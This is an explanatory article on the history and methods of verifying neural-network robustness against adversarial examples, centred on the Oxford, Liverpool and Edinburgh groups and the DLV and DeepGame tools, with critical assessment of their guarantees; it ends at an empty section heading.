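# Verifying the robustness of neural networks at Oxford, Liverpool and Edinburgh since 2017

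## Adversarial examples, certificates and the three research groups

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained neural network behaves as it should. For ordinary software, the aim is often to prove that a program computes exactly the function its author had in mind. This is mostly hopeless for neural networks. As Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks for such tasks. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. They have mostly studied robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer. Since 2017, groups at Oxford, Liverpool and Edinburgh have worked on how to state this property exactly and how to prove it.

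### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a class, such as "panda" or "7". A computer stores a grey picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Colour pictures need three numbers per pixel. Pictures in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. The classifier is a function f that turns such a list into a list of scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. If f(x) = (0.8, 0.2), the answer is class 1.

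The function consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and sends the sums through an activation function to the next layer. Most verification methods concentrate on ReLU (rectified linear unit), a very common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(u) = max(0, u). In a small example network from *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), the input (0, 1) gives the sums 1, −2 and 1 in the first hidden layer, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 1. The next layer's sums are 3, −2 and 8, which become 3, 0 and 8. Without ReLU, the layers would collapse into a single linear function and the network would be easy to check. Because each ReLU unit is either on or off, the number of on-off patterns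 to consider can double with every unit added.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a network's answer at will by altering a correctly classified picture by an amount too small to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Other networks often misclassified the same pictures, even when trained on different data. The usual illustration is a pair of panda pictures that look identical to a person, though the network labels only one of them "panda". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with this example.

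Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs little more than arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and an attacker may alter each pixel by at most ε. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative one. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the sum shifts by εmn. No pixel has moved by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of pixels: for 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01 it is already 0.78. To attack a whole network they took the same kind of step, using the gradient of the training loss J (the measure of error that training tries to reduce):

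x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the right answer. The attack needs only one gradient calculation per picture. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a colour photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time.

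Training on attacked pictures reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is a real improvement, but it was measured against only one attack, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. Researchers therefore want proofs of robustness.

A large enough change to a 7 turns it into a 1, so a network that changes its answer is not always wrong. The definition in Huang and colleagues' survey therefore includes a person's judgement. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x when the network and the person agree about x, x′ lies within a distance d of x, the person would give x′ the same class as x, and the network gives it a different one. No program can check what the person would answer. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), the Oxford paper that appeared at a conference in 2017, therefore assumes that a human observer would put everything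 in the region under study in the same class. This assumption is harmless when d is tiny but false when d is large, so whether it holds depends on the chosen d.

### Local robustness and the choice of distance

Local robustness at an input x is the statement

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The inputs x′ that qualify form a norm ball around x. A proof of the statement, for a given network, input and distance, is a certificate. There is also a weaker, targeted version, which asks only that one particular wrong class should never win: that no small change should turn a red traffic light into a green one, say.

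The formula does not include the correct label, so a network that labels a particular image of a 7 as a 1 throughout the ball is still locally robust there. The formula also does not constrain the network's behaviour outside the ball.

Distance can mean several things. If a picture of three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), is altered to x′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the pixel values change by 0, +0.3 and −0.4.

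| Distance | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels changed | 2 |
| L1 | the sizes of the changes, added up | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| L2 | the straight-line distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 0.4 |

Strictly, L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count where it was. (The survey puts the trouble in the triangle inequality, which L0 in fact satisfies.)

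An L-infinity ball of radius 0.2 is a box in which each pixel may independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.2. That suits sensor noise or a shift in brightness. L0 suits a few damaged pixels, and the survey shows a traffic-light picture in which altering one pixel changed a network's answer from "green" to "red". Albarghouthi compares the measures on a handwritten 7 with a white dot added to its black background. The dot puts the picture at distance 1 from the original under both L2 and L-infinity. But the L-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every possible picture, even all-black and all-white ones, so a network could be robust on it only by giving the same answer to everything. The L2 ball of radius 1 includes the picture with the dot but excludes most others. L-infinity works better for brightness, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 is a distance of only 0.2 under L-infinity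 but 5.6 under L2. A certificate in one distance therefore gives only a weak guarantee when converted to another. Convenience also affects the choice. According to Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, L-infinity and L1 are common because they lead to linear constraints.

### Proof, testing, and what a verifier may answer

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and checking its outputs. It takes little compute and works on large networks, but it cannot try every input in a norm ball. Even if each of 784 pixels could take only three values, there would be 3^784 images to try, a number with 375 digits. A proof has to cover all of them at once by reasoning about the function the network computes.

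*Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), from the Edinburgh group, illustrates the difference with a network of one unit that should compute the logical AND of two inputs, A and B. The unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. After training, the sum was, with rounding, −0.184 + 0.194A + 0.195B. The goal is to prove that the unit outputs 1 whenever A and B both lie between 0.7 and 1.5. The paper's first program tests the points of a grid, and someone must then prove by hand that the grid is fine enough and covers the region. This proof matters in practice, because the grid in the printed code stops at 0.95 and misses most of the region. A direct proof takes one line. Both weights are positive, so the sum is smallest at A = B = 0.7, where it is about 0.088, which is above zero.

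The same numbers also show how little a certificate covers. The unit is provably robust around (1, 1), but at A = 1 and B = 0 its sum is about 0.010, so it answers 1 where AND requires 0. The paper also offers −0.9 + 0.5A + 0.5B as a suitable solution. This second unit gets all four rows of the truth table right but fails the robustness property, because its sum at A = B = 0.7 is −0.2.

A program that looks for such proofs is a verifier. It can answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier answers "holds". They call it complete if it never answers "unknown" and answers "violated" only when the property fails. A third requirement, termination, is that it finishes in a finite number of steps. A verifier that meets all three requirements always gives the right answer, but it may take impractically long. Soundness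 alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. Finding the exact set of scores that a norm ball can produce takes a lot of computation, so they calculate a larger, simpler set that contains it. Suppose, in Albarghouthi's example, that the calculation puts the score of class 1 between 0.1 and 0.2 and the score of class 2 between 0.3 and 0.4. Class 2 then wins everywhere in the ball, and the property holds. If the ranges are instead 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.15 to 0.4, they overlap. Class 1 may win somewhere in the ball, or the ranges may overlap only because the calculated set is too large, and the calculation doesn't show which. A failed proof is therefore not in itself evidence of an adversarial example. Testing, by contrast, can find a violation but cannot prove that the property holds, however many tests the network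 passes.

Huang and colleagues' survey also includes weaker guarantees. A verifier may give a one-sided bound, or a pair of bounds that converge on the true value as the program runs. When a mathematical proof cannot be obtained, the verifier may give a result with a stated error tolerance.

### Oxford and Liverpool

Marta Kwiatkowska, Professor of Computing Systems at Oxford, worked on verifying systems that involve chance before she turned to neural networks. The University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* page lists earlier doctoral theses on wireless networks, medical devices and DNA nanotechnology. Xiaowei Huang was a research officer in the group from 2015 to 2017, and Min Wu began a doctorate there in 2015. They wrote the 2017 paper with Kwiatkowska and Sen Wang. Its method exhaustively searches a region around one image for adversarial examples. The work was funded by Mobile Autonomy,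 a programme grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main British funder in these fields. According to the University of Oxford's *Projects* page, the engineer Paul Newman led the programme, and Kwiatkowska was one of the co-investigators. The grant was for robotics, which helps to explain why so many of the early examples involve cars and traffic signs.

Kwiatkowska's next large grant was FUN2MODEL, an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) worth €2.4 million over five years, according to the University of Oxford's notice of the award. The project started on 1 October 2019, and Oxford later advertised research posts on it that ran until 30 September 2025. According to the project's objective in CORDIS, the EU's research database, existing work on robustness was "limited to simple properties", and the project was to go beyond perception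 to agents that make decisions and interact. Kwiatkowska is still at Oxford, where the group's page lists a research post running from 2024 to 2026.

Oxford also had a separate group of machine-learning researchers around M. Pawan Kumar and Philip Torr. They treated the problem as one of optimisation and were interested in complete verification.

Huang had moved to Liverpool by the end of 2017. His slides, *Verification of Deep Learning Systems* (Huang, 2017), carry the university's name and are dated 25 December. Ties with Oxford remained close, and the 2018 survey has authors at both universities. Another author, Wenjie Ruan, worked in Kwiatkowska's group from 2017 to 2019 and is listed under Lancaster University. The work at Liverpool and its funding leaned towards testing and reliability. The survey acknowledges a project on test coverage from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory,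 and the EU's FOCETA project, on engineering trustworthy autonomous systems, later supported the Liverpool group.

### Edinburgh

The Edinburgh group began with teaching. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, a logician and programming-language researcher, launched the Lab for AI and Verification (LAIV) at Heriot-Watt University in March 2019. In a talk that May, *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses*, Komendantskaya (2019) called it a grass-roots lab and counted 12 people, including four doctoral and three master's students. According to its founding paper, which is also the source of the AND example, Heriot-Watt had opened more than a dozen master's degrees in AI and robotics, but none of the usual courses taught verification, and students in the 2018–19 intake were asking for dissertation projects in it. LAIV was meant to involve those students in verification projects and make up for the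 missing courses with seminars and reading groups. The lab also planned exercises for the university's 2019–20 course on data mining and machine learning.

Two master's projects started from DLV, the program behind Oxford's 2017 paper. Komendantskaya and colleagues judged it a good challenge for strong students but likely to discourage average ones. They then tried the AND unit in different languages. Python with Z3, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a formula containing arithmetic can be true), was quick to learn. But Z3 could access only the numbers that the student's code passed back and forth, not the network, and a small change to one line made the conversion of those numbers fail. Coq, a proof assistant that checks proofs a person writes, let them state theorems about the network directly, but computing the unit's output on a single input produced a few hundred lines of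 unevaluated code. F*, a Microsoft language that passes arithmetic to Z3, proved the robustness property automatically. Although one unit is a very small test, it persuaded the group that the programming language was a large part of the difficulty.

That conviction shaped the next grant, AISEC ("AI Secure and Explainable by Construction"), a £3 million EPSRC project according to the University of Southampton's *Professor Ekaterina Komendantskaya* page. Heriot-Watt led it, with the University of Edinburgh's security and privacy group and Strathclyde's programming-language group as co-hosts. AISEC's stated plan was to turn policies such as laws and safety standards into properties that a program can check, then build those properties into the software through types, the annotations a programming language uses to restrict what a piece of code may do. The investigators therefore included a professor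 of legal theory, Burkhard Schafer, as well as computer scientists such as David Aspinall at Edinburgh and Robert Atkey at Strathclyde. The team's main product is Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network must do.

Some of the team have since left Scotland. Luca Arnaboldi, a research associate at Edinburgh, was at Birmingham by August 2023, and Matthew Daggitt, a research associate at Heriot-Watt, was at the University of Western Australia by January 2025. Komendantskaya is now a professor at both Heriot-Watt and Southampton, and a personal web page, current in 2026, also lists a project in the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. The teaching continues on a larger scale through D2AIR, a centre for doctoral training in dependable AI for robotics, where Heriot-Watt and the University of Edinburgh run a joint four-year PhD programme.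 By September 2024, the AISEC team reported that PhD students were learning verification with Vehicle.

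## Safety of a single decision: the 2017 Oxford method

DLV (Deep Learning Verification), the starting point for two Edinburgh master's projects, comes from a paper that Huang and colleagues posted in October 2016 and presented at the conference Computer Aided Verification (CAV) in 2017. DLV takes a trained network and one image, and looks for changes to the image that alter the network's answer. If it finds one, the user has an adversarial example. If it searches a whole region and finds none, it declares the network safe for that image. Several existing attack methods could also find adversarial examples, but their failure to find one did not show that none existed. DLV's "safe" verdict was supposed to show this for the region searched. That is hard to justify because a region can contain infinitely many points and a program can visit only finitely many.

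### Regions, manipulations and ladders

DLV can search any layer of the network as well as the pixels. When a network processes an image x, each layer k produces a list of numbers, called the activation of x in that layer. Layer 0 is the image itself. A region η is a set of activations around the activation of x in layer k. The network is safe for x and η if the remaining layers assign every activation in η to the same class as x. When k is 0 and η is a norm ball, safety is the same as local robustness.

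The assumption that a person would put the whole region in one class must also hold in the hidden layers. It is harder to interpret there, because a person can't recognize a car from a few thousand activations.

A manipulation δ moves one activation to another. It can represent a scratch, bad weather or a different camera angle, and users can define their own. DLV uses a simpler version, in which it selects some of the layer's units and, for each one, adds a fixed step, subtracts it or leaves the value unchanged. Two units give 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 manipulations, since the combination that changes neither unit is excluded. Each manipulation defines a box with the old and new activations at opposite corners. A set of manipulations is valid at a point if their boxes together surround it, so that the search can leave in every direction.

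DLV applies manipulations one after another until the next would leave the region. The resulting sequence of activations is called a ladder. Liu and colleagues describe ladders as the branches of a search tree, with x at the root and one branch from each node for every valid manipulation. The set of ladders is complete if no branch is missing, and covering if the boxes along the ladders fill the whole region.

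DLV then counts the steps along each ladder at which the class assigned by the network changes. The region's variation is the largest of these counts, so a variation of 0 means that the class doesn't change on any ladder. If the variation is 0 and the ladders are complete and covering, the network is "safe with respect to the manipulations".

### When a search amounts to a proof

This second kind of safety concerns only the points on the ladders. Theorem 1 states that if every point in the region has the same class, then so do the points on the ladders. Theorem 2 states that when the manipulations are minimal, the whole region is safe if no ladder shows a class change.

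A manipulation is minimal if one cannot split it into two finer ones at a point whose class differs from the classes at both ends. Suppose a network with a single input classifies every value as "cat" except those between 0.42 and 0.47, which it classifies as "dog". A search in steps of 0.1 finds "cat" at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, and reports 0-variation. The step from 0.4 to 0.5 is not minimal, because one can split it at 0.45, where the class is "dog".

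The same idea explains why Theorem 2 holds. Suppose that every point on the ladders has the class of x but some other point y in the region does not. The boxes cover the region, so y lies in the box of some step from a to b. One can then go from a to y to b instead. The class of y differs from that of both a and b, so the step from a to b was not minimal.

Minimal manipulations exist for digital images because an 8-bit pixel has only 256 possible values, with nothing between one value and the next. But changing each pixel of an MNIST digit by at most one step gives 3^784 possible images. Huang and colleagues call the search in unit steps "exhaustive, albeit impractical", and they say that even determining whether a given set of manipulations is minimal is intractable for a deep network. Hidden layers have no natural unit, so the step size there is a setting that the user chooses.

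The theorem is correct, but in practice nobody can establish its condition. Within months, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that a "safe" verdict from DLV holds only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region. They said their own verifier could rule out "irregularities hiding between the discrete points". According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a grid that is too coarse always risks missing violations.

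Other accounts have been less careful. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) presents DLV as sound and complete. It mentions that the manipulations are minimal, but not that this is a condition nobody can establish in practice. Huang and colleagues themselves, in their 2018 survey, describe the framework as guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. Liu and colleagues correctly state that the original DLV is sound only if the search tree is minimal. Their reimplementation returns "holds" only when a separate calculation of the network's possible outputs confirms it, which makes it sound but no longer complete.

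### Working through the layers

Huang and colleagues could not make the steps in the input small enough, so they tried to refine the search by searching deeper layers of the network. They relied on the common view that deeper layers separate the classes more cleanly. If so, a search over a grid of activations may find a class change that a search over a coarse grid of images misses.

The user chooses a starting layer. DLV repeats the following steps, layer by layer, until it finds an adversarial example, reaches the final layer or runs out of time.

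DLV starts by choosing a region for the current layer. If it has just moved from a shallower layer, the new region must cover the old one when mapped back to that layer. Otherwise the search would miss part of the old region.

The method then refines the manipulations. Every step in the shallower layer must correspond to a sequence of steps in the deeper one, so that the search revisits the old points and visits new ones between them. By Theorem 3, if this condition holds, safety with respect to the manipulations in the deeper layer implies safety with respect to those in the shallower layer.

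DLV writes the conditions on regions and steps as formulas, and the SMT solver Z3 looks for values that satisfy them. The exact condition on steps tended to produce very small steps and an unacceptable amount of computation, so DLV uses a looser one. An old point no longer has to coincide with a new one, but only has to lie in the box between two new points at most a set distance ε apart. Huang and colleagues state Theorem 3 for the exact condition, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to DLV.

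Once the region and the steps are defined, DLV checks the ladders for class changes, again with Z3. To find the class of a hidden activation, it works backwards through the layers to an image that produces this activation, then runs the network on that image. Mapping back also helps to rule out false alarms, where a hidden activation leads to the wrong class but no image in the original region produces it. If the search starts in a hidden layer and the user has specified no region of images, DLV can only check that some image produces the activation, however far that image is from x.

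### Which units the search moves

Even a coarse grid is far too large to search if every unit's activation may change, since the first layer of the paper's MNIST network has 21,632 units. DLV therefore selects a limited number of units, those whose activations are furthest from the layer's average. The authors reasoned that extreme activations carry the most explicit knowledge about the image, so changing them is most likely to change the class. They also tried choosing units by their derivatives, which worked less well.

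This is a sensible way to look for adversarial examples but a much weaker basis for ruling them out, because a unit with an average activation may still affect the decision.

DLV then divides the selected units into small groups, which Huang and colleagues call features, and searches one group at a time. They count two options per unit, so dividing 150 units into thirty groups of five reduces the number of combinations from 2^150, a 46-digit number, to 30 × 2^5 = 960.

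This enormous saving depends on the assumption that the features are independent. The authors support it by analogy with a picture of a dog, in which the shapes of the eyes and ears can be treated separately. But a search that takes the groups one by one can miss a class change that requires moving units in different groups together. Suppose that the class changes when the sum of two activations exceeds 1.5, that both start at 0, and that each can rise by 1. If the two units belong to different groups, raising either alone gives a sum of 1 and leaves the class unchanged, while raising both gives 2 and changes it.

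### An example in two dimensions

The network in the paper's smallest experiment has only two inputs, so a two-dimensional plot can show the whole search. Huang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 points to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each and is more than 99% accurate.

In one example, each coordinate of the point (3.59, 1.11) can change by up to 1, which gives a square from 2.59 to 4.59 in the first coordinate and from 0.11 to 2.11 in the second. With a step of 1, there are nine points to check: the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. The network assigns all nine to the same class, so DLV reports that it is safe in the input layer with respect to these manipulations.

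The square is not safe, because the boundary between the classes cuts through it, but all nine points lie on the same side. DLV goes on to the first hidden layer, selects units 17 and 19, and lets their activations vary by 3.6 and 3.52 in either direction. When it maps the new grid back to the plane, one of the points falls on the other side of the boundary, which shows that the network is unsafe.

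The paper uses the example to show why deeper layers help, and it does, but it also shows that a "safe" verdict from DLV can be wrong about the region. If the search had ended after the input layer, DLV would have given a false result for a problem with two inputs and a network of 60 hidden units. The method provides no way to tell at which layer the grid has become fine enough.

### Experiments on images

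Huang and colleagues ran the image experiments on a MacBook Pro with 8 GB of memory. They used networks trained on three standard image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For ImageNet they used VGG16, a 16-layer model from a 2014 competition.

| Data | Parameters in the network | Starting layer | Units selected, at most | Time to find an adversarial example |
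|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600,810 | 1 | 150 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | 1 | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| ImageNet | 138,357,544 | 2 | 20,000 | not stated |

On MNIST, each selected unit could rise or fall by 1. For most images, DLV found a way to change the class by altering fewer than 100 units, and for some, fewer than 30. When the authors limited the search to 40 units, about 0.2% of the first layer, DLV ran through the entire network to the output layer and reported every layer safe.

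For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, the researchers raised the number of units in steps from 25 to 145. The network's classification did not change until the last setting, when it became "truck". In other pictures, the network misclassified a car as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane or a horse. A person can see the changes but would still name the right object.

The ImageNet experiments include two photographs of street signs. For one, DLV changed 6,346 of the 3,211,264 units in the second layer, and VGG16 then labelled the sign a birdhouse. For the other, DLV found no class change with 20,000 units. The team also tested DLV on the German traffic sign benchmark. In the talk *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, Kwiatkowska (2018) showed a stop sign and an 80 speed limit sign that a network classified as 30 speed limits.

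The researchers also compared DLV with two attacks: the gradient-sign attack, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, and JSMA, which uses partial derivatives to pick a few pixels to change. According to a slide in Kwiatkowska's talk, the gradient-sign attack was the fastest per image. At success rates of about 98%, JSMA needed the smallest changes on average, followed by DLV and then the gradient-sign attack. Another line on the same slide lists DLV as finding closer examples than JSMA, which is hard to reconcile with this ranking. DLV was therefore a competitive attack, but the comparison does not test its "safe" verdicts, because the other two methods do not give any.

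### What "safe for 20,000 dimensions" covers

DLV found no class change for the second street sign in a very large network, but it searched only a limited set of changes, according to the settings in the paper's appendix. It took the 20,000 units of the second layer whose activations were furthest from the average, and each could go up by 1.0, go down by 1.0 or stay the same. DLV searched these units in groups of five, assuming that the groups were independent.

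The verdict does not cover the other 3,191,264 units, which make up 99.4% of the layer. It also does not cover class changes that need units from several groups at once, or activations between the steps, since nobody showed that a step of 1.0 was minimal. Because the search began in a hidden layer, the result does not guarantee that the classification survives a change of, say, 0.01 in every pixel. A slight change in the light would probably alter a great many of the units that DLV did not vary.

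The verdict is best read as a record of a search. About 6,000 changes were enough to alter the network's answer on one sign, while a search over 20,000 units did not alter its answer on the other. This suggests, but does not prove, that the second decision is more robust.

### Objections and cost

The best-known criticism came from Goodfellow and Papernot's June 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. They too thought that testing alone could not guarantee security, and they credited DLV with reaching much larger networks than earlier verifiers had. But they did not accept its results as guarantees, because DLV assumes that only some of the hidden units are relevant to each input. It could therefore miss an adversarial example that works by changing one of the others.

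This objection seems strictly correct, and it is consistent with the paper's definitions, in which safety is relative to a given region and given manipulations. A user could address the objection by selecting every unit, but then the search would never finish. In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues called verification exponential in the number of features, with "prohibitive complexity for larger images". They hoped that parallel computing would help, and suggested looking for a symbolic method that would handle many points together.

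Goodfellow and Papernot had two more objections, which apply to any proof of local robustness, including those from Reluplex. First, a verifier checks the regions around particular inputs, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which a network should be stable. A self-driving car, for example, will encounter street signs that are in no data set. Second, the shape of the region is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small norm balls because people agree that everything in a small enough ball belongs to one class, but the set of pictures that a person would call a stop sign is presumably much larger and far less regular.

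The Oxford group did not really dispute these points. The 2017 paper defines safety for a single input and does not consider the distribution of inputs. In the 2018 talk, Kwiatkowska presented safety at a point as one part of a larger assurance process and named the choice of meaningful regions and manipulations as the main challenge. The group later addressed the gaps between grid points with search methods that treat the problem as a game and use a Lipschitz constant to calculate how fine the grid must be.

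### Was it the first?

In 2021 the University of Liverpool, where Huang had moved, submitted the paper by Huang and colleagues to the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of university research. The university wrote that the paper "initiated the study of the safety verification problem for modern deep neural networks" and cited a blog post by Goodfellow as evidence.

If this is the June 2017 post, it is poor evidence that DLV came first. In it, Goodfellow and Papernot credit the first verification system to Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa, and describe DLV as an improvement on it. The Genoa paper was not obscure. Huang and colleagues cite it, and *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls it seminal. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post from a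 few weeks before the Oxford preprint, discusses it as the first relevant paper its author found in the software verification literature.

Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), studied a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. They called the network safe if its output stays within fixed limits for every allowed input. This property differs from the one in the Oxford paper and from the constant class that Goodfellow and Papernot attribute to Pulina and Tacchella. Their tool, NEVER, replaces the network's smooth activation function with a staircase of boxes that contains it, then uses a solver to check whether the output can leave the limits. If the solver finds a violation that does not occur in the real network, NEVER makes the boxes smaller and tries again.

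The correct positions in the training data all lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. The tool NEVER found that the network's output could exceed this distance, and even 0.55 metres. It then proved in about six seconds that the output cannot exceed 0.575 metres.

That proof covers every point of a continuous region without any assumption about minimal steps. In this respect, the 2010 result is stronger than any DLV result. But the networks were tiny. Huang and colleagues put the method's limit at three hidden units, Goodfellow and Papernot at fewer than a dozen, and Katz and colleagues, who also count a 2012 paper, at 20.

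Reluplex appeared in February 2017, four months after the Oxford preprint, which it cites as recent work, so its date does not undermine the claim. But Reluplex could prove local robustness over a continuous region for networks with 300 ReLU units.

The claim in the assessment therefore depends on the word "modern". DLV was an early attempt, and according to the published accounts the first, to apply a verification method to image classifiers of the size then in use, and it drew attention to the problem. But the verification of neural networks was already at least six years old. The paper's abstract makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, namely that DLV is the first SMT-based framework for multi-layer networks that works directly on the network's code and explores it layer by layer.

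## The largest safe distance around an input

A check of local robustness applies to one distance d, which the user has to choose. If the check finds a violation at d = 0.3, the nearest adversarial example may lie at 0.29 or at 0.001. The groups at Oxford and Liverpool therefore tried to calculate the distance itself. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define the maximum safe radius of an input x as the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example:

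MSR(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d and argmax f(x′) ≠ argmax f(x) }

All inputs closer to x than the largest safe radius have the same class as x. The distance d now only limits how far the search extends. If there is no adversarial example within d, the definition sets the radius to slightly more than d.

An attack gives an upper bound on the radius. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 2.84, the radius is at most 2.84, but the attack may have missed a closer one. A better attack can tighten this bound, but a lower bound requires a proof. The Oxford and Liverpool researchers developed two main ways to prove lower bounds, one based on a game and the other on global optimisation.

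### Margins and Lipschitz constants

Both methods rely on Lipschitz constants. If h_c is a Lipschitz constant for the score of class c, then moving the input by a distance r changes that score by at most h_c · r. All the usual layer types have such a constant when the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are.

The calculation also needs the margin g(x), the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, which takes one run of the network to find. Suppose that the margin is 0.5 and that the constants of the winning class and any rival sum to at most 10. Moving the input by r can then narrow the gap by at most 10r, so the class cannot change before r reaches 0.05, which is the proven safe radius.

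A Lipschitz constant has to bound the steepest slope anywhere, so the radius proven this way is usually much smaller than the true one. One remedy is to repeat the calculation at many points around x and combine the small safe balls.

### The grid

DeepGame, a tool by Wu and colleagues, searches a grid to find the largest safe distance around an input x. At each grid point, every pixel differs from its value in x by a whole number of steps of size τ. DLV also searched a grid, but its users could not establish that the steps were small enough. A Lipschitz constant makes it possible to test whether they are.

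With n pixels, opposite corners of a grid cell are at a distance of

d(k, τ) = (n · τ^k)^(1/k)

under the distance L_k. This is nτ for L1, √n · τ for L2 and just τ for L-infinity. The centre of the cell is the point furthest from all the corners, and it is half of d(k, τ) away from them. The grid is therefore fine enough if the safe ball around each grid point has at least this radius:

d(k, τ) ≤ 2g(x′) / H for every grid point x′ in the region

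where H is the largest sum of the winning class's constant and a rival's. By the paper's Theorem 1, the distance from x to the nearest adversarial grid point is then at most half of d(k, τ) greater than the maximum safe radius.

For an MNIST digit under L2, d(2, τ) is 28τ. With a margin of 0.5 and H = 10, the right-hand side is 0.1, so τ must be at most 0.1/28, or about 0.0036. That is slightly finer than the steps of an 8-bit image, which are about 0.0039. Each pixel can take about 280 values, and 280^784 is a number with more than 1,900 digits. Smaller margins or larger Lipschitz constants require an even finer grid. (The paper has the number of grid points falling as the constant rises, which is the wrong way round.)

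### Two players

No program can check that many points, so the order of the search matters. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced a game to guide the search, and DeepGame extends it. An algorithm first divides the picture into features, which are non-overlapping groups of pixels. It may use SIFT, a standard method for finding distinctive points in pictures, or rank the pixels by how strongly they affect the network's answer. Player I then picks a feature, and Player II picks a value within that feature and raises or lowers it by τ. They repeat this until the class changes or the picture leaves the region. The result of a play is the distance between the final picture and x.

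For the maximum safe radius, the players cooperate, and both try to minimise this distance. The shortest distance they can achieve is the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point, whatever the features are, because the players can reach every grid point. The features only affect how soon the players find a close adversarial point.

DeepGame gets its upper bounds from Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. The search builds a tree of moves, plays at random from the new positions to the end, then spends more time on the branches that gave good results. Each play that ends in a different class gives an adversarial example, and the upper bound is the distance from the input to the closest one so far.

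The lower bounds come from A*, a search algorithm that always expands the position with the shortest estimated total distance to a class change. The picture must move at least the margin divided by H before its class can change, so the estimate adds that amount to the distance already covered. Once A* has examined every position up to a given depth without finding a class change, DeepGame raises the lower bound.

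Wu and colleagues treat all positions at the same depth as equally far from x, and the estimate adds up distances along the path. This is a problem under L2, where two steps on different pixels lead to a distance of 1.41τ, but two on the same pixel lead to 2τ. A valid lower bound must use the smallest distance at each depth, which grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the number of positions grows exponentially. The paper estimates that the game tree has roughly 1000^20 nodes for small pictures and 50000^100 for ImageNet photographs.

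### How far the bounds converged

In the experiments, the upper bound under L2 for one MNIST image of a 4 fell to 2.84, and the lower bound rose to 0.012. The upper bound was still more than 230 times the lower one, and the true radius could lie anywhere between them. Each update to the upper bound took minutes. Updates to the lower bound also took minutes at first, but hours once the tree had grown.

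By Theorem 1, one has to subtract half of d(k, τ) from a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial grid point to get a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. With the spacing from the example above, this correction is 0.05, so a bound of 0.012 would become negative and guarantee no safe distance.

DeepGame did better at finding adversarial examples. In a comparison on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, it changed 6.11 pixels on average, against 7.07 for the attack by Carlini and Wagner, 13.02 for DLV and 33.86 for JSMA. For this comparison the researchers deliberately let A* overestimate distances, which speeds up the search but gives up the lower bound. They also tested the network that won a traffic-light recognition competition run by Nexar, a dashboard-camera company. The network was more than 90% accurate, but changing a single pixel in one picture made it classify a red light as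 green with 90% confidence. The researchers then tried to get a "green" classification for the 500 pictures that the network had not already classified as green. They succeeded on all of them, with an average L0 distance of 3.23. Anyone can confirm these results without a Lipschitz constant by running the network on the altered pictures.

### Feature robustness

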